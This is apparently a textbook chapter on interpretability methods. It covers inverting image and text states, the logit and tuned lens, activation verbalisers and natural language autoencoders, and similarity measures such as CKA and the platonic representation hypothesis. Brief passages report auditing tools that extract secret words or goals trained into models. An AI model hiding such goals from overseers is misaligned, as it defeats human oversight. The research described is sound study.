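Some methods translate a whole internal state at once into a picture, a sentence or a description in ordinary English, rather than breaking it into neurons or dictionary features. The results are easy to read, but a method that relies on what pictures and sentences usually look like can fill gaps in the state with plausible details that may be wrong.

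### Pictures from states

Inversion starts from a target state T, which the network computed from some picture, and looks for a picture x that produces the same state. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) did this by gradient descent on the pixels. In the form given by *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the search minimises

ℓ(g(x), T) + λR(x)

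where g is the network up to the chosen layer, ℓ is a distance such as the squared difference, and R is a penalty on unnatural pictures. The search resembles the one that produces an image for a single neuron, except that the picture has to match every activation in the layer. One common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches.

The alternative is to train a decoder, a second network f that learns from many pictures and their states to minimise

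Σ ‖xᵢ − f(g(xᵢ))‖²

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, used this approach on a network trained on ImageNet. They reconstructed colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities.

Different pictures can share a state, and both methods have to pick one. Suppose a layer only averages two neighbouring pixels, and its state is 0.5. The pixels could have been (0, 1), (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). A search with a total-variation penalty returns (0.5, 0.5) because it is the smoothest. A decoder trained on pictures that were half (0, 1) and half (1, 0) also returns (0.5, 0.5), because the average has the lowest squared error, even though it wasn't in the training data. This averaging explains why early decoders produced blurry images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on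 Deep Networks* (2016) got much sharper pictures from the classifier AlexNet by training the decoder to match features as well as pixels, although the sharp edges in such pictures can also be guesses.

The 2014 paper describes its penalties as having the advantage of restoring low-level image statistics that the representation removed. This makes the picture easier to make out, but the restored texture is not evidence about the state. Colours recovered from class probabilities may not be evidence either, because a decoder could learn that fire engines are usually red and paint one red whatever the photograph showed.

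A researcher can test whether a detail came from the internal state or from the decoder by changing that detail in the original picture. If the fire engine is changed to yellow and the decoder still produces a red one, the red came from the decoder. Repeating a search from different random starting pictures also helps, because the state does not determine the details that vary between results. Feeding the reconstruction back through the network is a weaker check, because a matching state shows only that the picture could have produced that state, not that it is the original.

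### Sentences from embeddings

Text is harder to search by gradient descent because words can't change by small amounts. Vec2Text, the method introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), makes a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

1. A trained model turns the target embedding e into a first guess at the text.
2. The original encoder embeds the guess, giving ê.
3. A second trained model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
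4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for example 20 times.

If the text was "a red cube to the left of a blue ball" and the first guess swapped the colours, ê would be close but not equal to e, and the corrector could learn what kind of mistake produces that difference. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, formally describes the corrector's inputs.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) recounts that Vec2Text, in its best setting, recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Exact recovery requires the right words in the right order, so these embeddings hold much more than a topic. The corrector's knowledge of English also helps, because it can rule out the vast majority of word sequences without using the embedding. A test on random words would remove most of that help.

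### Why a language model's state determines its prompt

Vec2Text often succeeds, but it doesn't guarantee that two texts never share an embedding. For language models that read from left to right, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, the function from a prompt to the state at its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states.

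The proof begins with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so D is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for instance by making an attention head copy the first token at which the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making D zero, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

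After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in that set, and so produce a collision, is still zero. This is because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into something with no volume, except at a set of points that itself has no volume. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result extends from one pair to all pairs of such prompts.

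The theorem requires smooth activation functions and starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution. It can fail if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding. It also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. The last state in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes nearly 16,000 bits to specify because the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore share a stored state at that precision, though nearly all possible prompts are gibberish.

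Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, both far above their threshold for a collision, 0.000001. They also found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models at lower precision.

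The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. A tenth of the prompts were random tokens, so SIPIT's success did not depend on guessing likely English.

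SIPIT needs the model's weights and a state for each token. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that to later work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a gradient-based search from the last layer's states. It likewise notes that only one input is correct, but that computing it is difficult.

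### Present but not usable

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. That follows from their injectivity theorem, at least up to rounding. They also call injectivity a sound foundation for probing. That claim is too strong, because the theorem also holds for untrained models, which have learned nothing.

A state that determines the prompt "7,387 × 9,241 =" also determines the product, since anyone who recovered the prompt could do the multiplication. The model may still be unable to do it. Injectivity guarantees information at Level 1, the most permissive of the standards described earlier, but not that any later layer can use it. For example, two distinct states may be only 0.001 apart, and the next layer may produce nearly the same output for both.

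The gap is wider for images. If pixel values are continuous, no continuous function can map the 150,528 numbers of a picture to a 768-number class token without giving some different pictures the same vector. Real pixel values come in steps, so a version of the theorem might still hold for them. Nikolaou and colleagues list vision transformers as an open problem. But a vision model whose states clearly distinguished two nearly identical shades would be poor at recognising objects.

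### Reading a middle layer through the output layer

A more direct way to ask what a language model could do with a state is to use the part of the model that already turns states into words. At the end of a run, the model multiplies its final state by an output matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the state h from an earlier layer:

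p = softmax(Wh)

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if the remaining layers added nothing. (Real models also rescale the state first.)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, whose rows in W are (2, 0) for "cube", (0, 2) for "ball" and (−1, −1) for "sky". At layer 8 the state is (1, ½), so the logits are 2, 1 and −1.5, and the probabilities are 72%, 26% and 2%.

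| Layer and method | State | Cube | Ball | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, logit lens | (0, 1) | 11% | 84% | 4% |
| 8, logit lens | (1, ½) | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 12, the model's own output | (2, 0) | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 2, tuned lens | (0, 1), moved to (1, 0) | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The first row seems to show the model initially predicting "ball" and then revising that prediction, but layer 2 may instead store "cube" along the axis that the output layer uses for "ball". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gibberish that the logit lens often produces in early layers to this kind of mismatch, because the states in those layers aren't yet in the format that the output matrix reads.

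The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

p = softmax(W(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b so that p comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction across many texts. In the example, A swaps the two coordinates. The 2023 paper found that the plain lens favours some words over others until the end of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the plain lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In the BLOOM model where the paper compared the two lenses, the tuned lens predicted the next token substantially better.

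The tuned lens is a linear probe trained with the model's own outputs as labels. It can therefore reveal that an early state predicts the answer "cube" before any layer has worked it out, for example because certain words in the prompt usually lead to that answer. For this reason, its results don't establish the claim in *Agentic Large Language Models* that facts emerge earlier in the network than the plain lens suggests. Both lenses also show a state only as a prediction of the next token. At "cube" in "a red cube to the left", they would probably predict "to" or "on" and reveal nothing about the colour.

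### Language models that describe activations

To decode a state into more than one word, researchers insert it into the input of a language model, called a verbaliser, and have that model describe it. Patchscopes, an early method, needs no training. It puts the state in a prompt in place of a word's vector and lets the model continue the text. LatentQA instead trains the verbaliser on activations paired with questions and answers.

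These descriptions can be right without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained verbaliser and Patchscopes on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained verbaliser averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also averaged 64% when given only the input text, without any activations. When the researchers reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, they matched the trained verbaliser on most of the questions. A verbaliser may therefore be recovering the country's name from the activations and supplying the currency from its own knowledge.

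They then fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbaliser, on invented people with invented attributes, and both methods scored zero. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser was trained on these people, yet it answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the attribute. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but a faithful translation would have contained none of these facts.

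Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a broader mixture of about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words just before or after the activations. Their oracle adds each target activation v to the state h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

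h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

One test used versions of Gemma 2 9B that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In a version with fictional people, the target's prompt contained only a name, and the facts were only in the target's weights. Oracles were about 14% accurate on models with public weights and 35% accurate on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained verbaliser was about 5% accurate on the public models. Oracles can therefore extract information that is absent from the text, but not reliably. They also answer even when they lack good evidence, because they weren't trained to express doubt.

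A model may be better at explaining another model's internal states when the two are similar. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Oracles need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of a state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by translating in both directions. A verbaliser turns the state h into a short English text z, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns z back into a state ĥ. Training lowers

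‖h − ĥ‖²

by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor do well. Before this stage, both models learn from Claude's guesses about what a language model would be attending to at that point in a text. Without such a start, training was unstable and some runs degenerated into garbled text. For three Claude models, the finished system reached an R² of 0.6 to 0.8 on states from about two-thirds of the way through the network.

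Some of these descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and the researchers then found training examples in which only the question had been translated.

The descriptions are much less reliable on details than on themes. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes an accuracy of 64% for claims about theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for details in the Opus 4.6 descriptions.

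Good reconstruction doesn't prevent this. The same post describes two systems trained on Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from deliberately false ones. They ended with almost the same R², 0.70 and 0.68. After the reconstruction training, a judge model rated 7.6% of the first system's claims as plausible, down from 21% beforehand, and 0.7% of the second's. Training did remove padding. When the researchers appended a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, it disappeared within 100 rounds. False statements survived because they helped the reconstructor. Many still quoted the last word correctly, and others may have been wrong in ways that varied systematically with the text.

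Šekrst and Geld (2026) state the general problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction requires a text that identifies the state, but such a text can do this without describing the state truthfully. Similarly, a library shelf mark leads to exactly one book but gives very little information about its plot.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the usefulness and accuracy of such descriptions separately. In the four released systems for open models, a reader with only the description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. Not all of these claims are errors about the state, since the state may encode a prediction of something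 the text hasn't mentioned. But one description of a passage about a singer's real name gave three different invented names.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own systems, the rate of invented claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. For example, if a state is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, the description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But the average of left and right is still zero, so the best single reconstruction doesn't improve and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state as well as the text, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. On Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, and the descriptions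 were about as useful.

### Checking a translation

A reader can check a reconstructed picture or sentence by comparing it with the original. Requiring an exact match is sensible for text but usually too strict for pictures. SIPIT also checks each token during reconstruction, accepting it only if it reproduces the internal state. Errors can be harder to notice in text because blur in a picture signals uncertainty, while a false sentence can still be fluent.

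| Translation | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Compare with the original; change one detail and repeat | Which plausible details came from the penalty or decoder |
| Recovered text | Compare words; run the text through the model again | Whether the model uses the information |
| Logit lens | Compare with the final prediction | Whether an early misreading is the model's or the lens's |
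| Description | Check each claim against the input | Claims about anything beyond the input |

The last row is the hardest to check, because readers can verify only the claims that the input already reveals, and not, for example, whether a model "suspects a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest giving more weight to themes that recur at several tokens, and true claims did recur more often. They also paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, which lowered R² only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on hidden codes in the wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) did find such codes in its own audit, but it also found that a probe could rank a verbaliser's true claims above its false ones, which offers a check independent of the reconstructor.

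A description can also be tested by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?*, using real behaviours whose causes had been tested. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Giving it activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

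The same kinds of tools have helped agents uncover goals or secrets that researchers had trained into a model, in cases where the transcript reveals little about them. Anyone using a description should therefore first give the input text to an ordinary language model and ask it the same question. If the answers match, the activations have added no information beyond the text.

Readers could test descriptions of an image generator's activations without relying on the input. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations in models that turn noise into a picture over many steps. If, at an early step, the verbaliser names an object that the prompt didn't mention, a reader can check whether that object appears in the finished picture.

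## Comparing the representations of two networks

The methods so far inspect one network at a time, but researchers also ask whether two networks represent the same inputs in the same way. For example, they might ask whether a vision model arranges pictures the way a language model arranges their captions. They can use a similarity score to answer this, but the result depends on which differences between the networks don't affect the score.

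### Why the activations don't match up

The first unit in a layer of one network need not correspond to the first unit in a layer of another. Training could have put the same feature in any unit, and the two layers may have different widths.

Two networks can give the same output even when their states differ by more than the order of the units. Suppose a later layer reads a state h by computing Wh. For any invertible matrix V, a network with the state Vh and the weights WV⁻¹ gives exactly the same output, because V⁻¹ cancels V. The task alone therefore can't determine which version training will reach. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small linear networks that compress and rebuild their input. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs ended with matching distances between their states for different inputs, however many examples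 they trained on. With the penalty, pairs matched reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

A comparison therefore has to treat some differences as irrelevant. Suppose network A gives these states for four pictures:

- Red cube (2, 1) and red ball (2, −1)
- Blue cube (−2, 1) and blue ball (−2, −1)

Network B rotates every state by a quarter turn, so the red cube becomes (−1, 2). Across the four pictures, the first activation in A has a correlation of zero with the first in B, and so does the second with the second, although nothing has changed except the axes. Network C doubles A's colour coordinate. Network D halves the colour coordinate and doubles the one for shape. The squared distances between pictures are:

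| Pair of pictures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Same shape, different colour | 16 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| Both different | 20 | 20 | 68 | 20 |

### Three ways to compare similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) correlates the ranks of the distances and uses distances based on cosines, which put the pairs in the same order here. Pictures differing in both properties are furthest apart in both A and D, but the two networks order the other pairs differently, and their score is 0.5. Some researchers correlate the distances themselves instead of their ranks, which would lower this score to −0.04.

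Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. After subtracting the average state, it calculates Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ for every pair of inputs in one network, and Lᵢⱼ in the same way for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

In network A, the red cube's dot products with the red cube, red ball, blue cube and blue ball are 5, 3, −3 and −5. In network D, they are 5, −3, 3 and −5. Multiplying each of A's dot products by the matching one from D and adding the results gives 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, while the squares in either network add up to 68. The other three pictures give the same totals, so CKA is 32/68 = 0.47.

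Nearest-neighbour overlap measures what share of each input's k nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. With k = 1, the red cube's nearest neighbour is the red ball in A but the blue cube in D. No picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 0. With k = 3, the overlap would be 1 for any two networks, because all three other pictures would count as neighbours.

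| Compared with A | Linear prediction (R²) | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, colour doubled | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| D, colour halved and shape doubled | 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0 |

Predicting one network's states from the other's with a linear model ignores any invertible linear map, so by this measure all four networks are the same. CKA ignores only rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of overall scale. RSA on ranks and neighbour overlap ignore those too, along with any other change that keeps the distances in the same order, such as doubling the colour coordinate here.

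RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap compare the pattern of similarities between inputs within each network, not the vectors themselves. This lets researchers compare layers of different widths, or pictures in one network with captions in another. But the scores don't show what any direction stands for. If red things were always rough and blue things always smooth, a network that stored texture could perfectly match one that stored colour.

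### Whether a rotation is enough

Whether two networks differ by a rotation or by a more general linear map is partly an empirical question. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied it by comparing two language models. For each word, they calculated the direction in a given layer's states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They then fitted a rotation between the two models' directions on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others.

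For each test word, they added the translated direction to the second model's states and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. Midway through the network, these changes correlated at 0.78 with those produced by the second model's own direction for the word. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, so the rotation achieved about 92% of that correlation.

Murphy and Brostow explain part of this by normalisation. A transformer layer rescales each state to a standard length before processing it. A rotation doesn't affect this step, so the layer's weights can compensate for it, but they can't compensate for a stretch that lengthens some states more than others. The angles between directions are therefore a real property of each model. Normalisation doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. For that, Murphy and Brostow offer only a conjecture,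 based on the hypothesis their paper is named after.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, training tasks and kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside.

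Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by measuring how much each image's nearest neighbours overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. They then compared the neighbours of Wikipedia pictures in vision models with the neighbours of the pictures' captions in language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

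Their explanation is that pictures and sentences are both produced by the same events. In the mathematical version, training brings together observations that occur close together in time and separates those that don't. Under certain conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together. If they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is 1.39. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, and vice versa, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for text. The two networks then learn the same table of similarities.

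Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a sentence may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect the information shared by the two inputs to limit alignment. More detailed captions raised the alignment scores, which supports this.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why larger models should converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. All three could make models more alike even if the representation they share is not a model of reality. For instance, the models might have learned the same biases from the internet.

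### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance, for two reasons.

One is width. If the inputs to one network are shuffled, so that its states no longer correspond to the other's, CKA doesn't fall to zero. Shi and colleagues give its average as

√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the networks' effective numbers of dimensions. These are smaller than the widths if most of the variation lies along a few directions. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each network, chance gives 0.10, and with 200 it gives 0.20. For neighbour overlap, chance gives k/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for ten neighbours whatever the width.

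The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance in the deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data:

1. Calculate the score s for the real pairs, including the search for the best layers.
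2. Shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle in every layer, and calculate the best score again.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
4. Set the threshold t at the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the real one.
5. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 would become 0.20, while a perfect score would stay at 1.

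Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, following the 2024 protocol. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to very close inputs showed no alignment after the correction, so the models shared neighbours but not the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

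### Disputes about the correction and the scale

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction could have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold for the best pair of layers depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the ones that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. In the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the chance level, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either midway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after the correction in all four families they tested.

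They conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question. That seems right, partly because the trends are fragile. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, model size had a correlation of 0.70 with CKA and 0.84 with neighbour overlap when the states were prepared in the original way. Scaling each state to length 1 changed these correlations to −1.00 and −0.92. Two of the four families also had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

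Koepke and colleagues question how well vision and language models agree about nearest neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so its nearest neighbours are just other vehicles. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model tended to find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car.

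Shi and colleagues point out that part of this fall in overlap reflects the change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to each item. The overlap is stable if k stays at 1% of the collection's size. But the change of scale can't explain all of the fall, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the members of each.

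More detailed captions closed only some of the gap. On ImageNet pictures, the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. The trend with ability that Huh and colleagues found has also weakened. Recent language models don't follow it when researchers measure ability by tests of science, general knowledge or logic, though it partly continues for tests closer to text prediction.

Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between language models and image classifiers never trained on text. They used these rotations to map a direction from one model into the other. Adding the mapped direction raised the score of the intended class or word in all 437 pairs of models, whichever model the direction came from. But the effect was only 20% to 23% of what the receiving model's own direction produced, and about two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes.

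### Alignment and content

As Landau and Keren argue, even perfect alignment would not solve the disjunction problem. If two models both place a horse in poor light among the dogs, their shared error raises the alignment score. The evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

They also cite the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the philosophical problem has practical consequences, since larger models offer more accidental correlations. But these problems are separate, because shuffling measures only how much similarity arises by accident. Both models would reliably mistake the horse for a dog, so their agreement would remain after the correction.

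### Superposition and shared features

Similarity scores can also be too low. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can store the same features and still get a low score if they pack those features into their activations differently.

Suppose two layers each have two activations and store four features, and each input has exactly one of them:

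| Feature | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cube | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ball | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The feature can be identified without error from either layer. But the vector for red points opposite the one for blue in layer A and opposite the one for cube in layer B, so the dot products differ and centered kernel alignment (CKA) is only 0.5.

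If a layer stores features z as Az, and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA and RSA on dot products depend only on AᵀA, the matrix of dot products between the features' directions. If two networks pack the same n features into m activations at random, and m is much smaller than n, their expected score is roughly m/n. With 1,000 features in 100 activations, the score would be about 0.1 even though the features are identical. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only some of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but compressed them more.

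Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to recover the features, then compared those instead of the raw activations. In simulations where the autoencoder had learned from the true features, the match was nearly perfect as long as the compression was mild enough for recovery. Features from pretrained vision and language models also aligned better than the raw activations did. But real networks may not pack features at random, so the drop in the simulated scores is not an estimate of how distorted real networks' scores are.

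Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, use the linear representation hypothesis to explain what models converge on. They propose that every good model assigns an input the same few attributes, such as red and round. The strengths and directions of these attributes vary from model to model, and limited training data adds noise.

If the directions that represent attributes are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two states depends mainly on how many attributes the inputs share. Inputs that share many will be neighbours in every model, but the exact distances depend on how strongly each model represents each attribute. This would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on the distances between them.

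Three results fit this account. Sparse autoencoder features often aligned better between vision and language models than the original states did. Subtracting each model's average state and scaling the results to length 1 consistently raised alignment. Representations also matched more closely across models for common words than for rare ones, and the shortfall was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, as expected if the cause were too few examples. These results don't rule out other accounts. For example, rare words could be harder to represent in any format.

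Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation that wider models score higher because width adds chance similarity. They found that wider models have more nearly perpendicular feature directions, which would make genuine alignment easier to detect, so chance may not fully explain the higher scores. Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't depend on why wider models score higher, though, because they measure the chance level by shuffling the models' real states.

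### Carrying out a comparison

An untrained control can change how we interpret a high score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Much of the similarity between trained models could therefore come from their shared architecture. Shuffling can't detect this, because untrained networks preserve real similarities between inputs.

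A comparison needs the following steps:

1. Choose inputs that match the claim. A claim about fine detail needs several similar items in each category, such as many photographs of cars. Remove near-duplicates, which any two models will treat as neighbours.
2. Choose the layers, the pooling and the preparation of the states in advance, or choose them on separate inputs. Repeat the comparison with at least one other reasonable preparation.
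3. Choose a measure by what it ignores. Linear prediction suits a claim about shared information, CKA one about overall geometry, and neighbour overlap one about local structure. For neighbour overlap, try several values of k, and keep k/n fixed when comparing collections of different sizes.
4. Shuffle the pairs and repeat the entire analysis, including any search over layers. For CKA, also report the debiased version, whose average under shuffling is zero.
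5. Run the analysis on untrained copies of both networks.
6. Compare two good models of the same kind to find a realistic maximum. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet test, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA.
7. If superposition could explain a low score, compare sparse autoencoder features as well, using more than one training run.

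Murphy and Brostow's comparison of word directions across families of language models includes several of these controls:

| What they compared | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Directions in late layers | 0.78 |
| The same directions with the words shuffled | 0.002 |
| The models' output matrices alone | 0.64 |
| Trained output matrices with untrained layers | 0.57 |
| Directions after removing what word statistics predict | 0.72 |

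The shuffled score shows that almost none of the 0.78 is due to chance. The scores for the output matrices show that most of it doesn't require trained layers, which add 0.21.

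## Changing a representation to test whether it is used

Probes, dictionaries and similarity scores describe the states a network produces on its own. They can't show what the network would have done if a state had been different, so they can't establish that it uses the information in that state. In the shape-sorting network described earlier, a probe could decode "red" perfectly from an activation that had no effect on the output.

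To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the state thought to carry it during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. They test Harding's criteria of use and misrepresentation in the same way. Yetman requires behaviour to change in a way that fits the state's supposed content, so if editing a state thought to represent "red" makes a model produce gibberish, that is not evidence that the state represents red.

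In all four common interventions, the weights, the input and everything computed before the edit stay fixed, and the network recomputes everything after the edit.

| Intervention | What else stays fixed | Prediction if the network uses colour | Other explanations for a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase colour | The rest of the state | Red and blue versions of an object get the same answer | Another pathway also carries colour |
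| Add a "red" direction (steering) | The rest of the state | Blue objects get the answers that red ones normally get | The push is too small, or later layers read a different direction |
| Copy a whole state from another run (patching) | States at other positions in the layer | The answer moves towards the other run's answer | Later layers get the same information from another position |
| Swap only the colour part (interchange) | The rest of the state, including shape | The answer fits the new colour and the old shape | The chosen part misses some of the colour information |

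### A network that detects red cubes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain interchange interventions with a two-unit network that is easy to adapt to cubes and balls. Let x₁ be 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and let x₂ be 1 for a cube and 0 for a ball. The network computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

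h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

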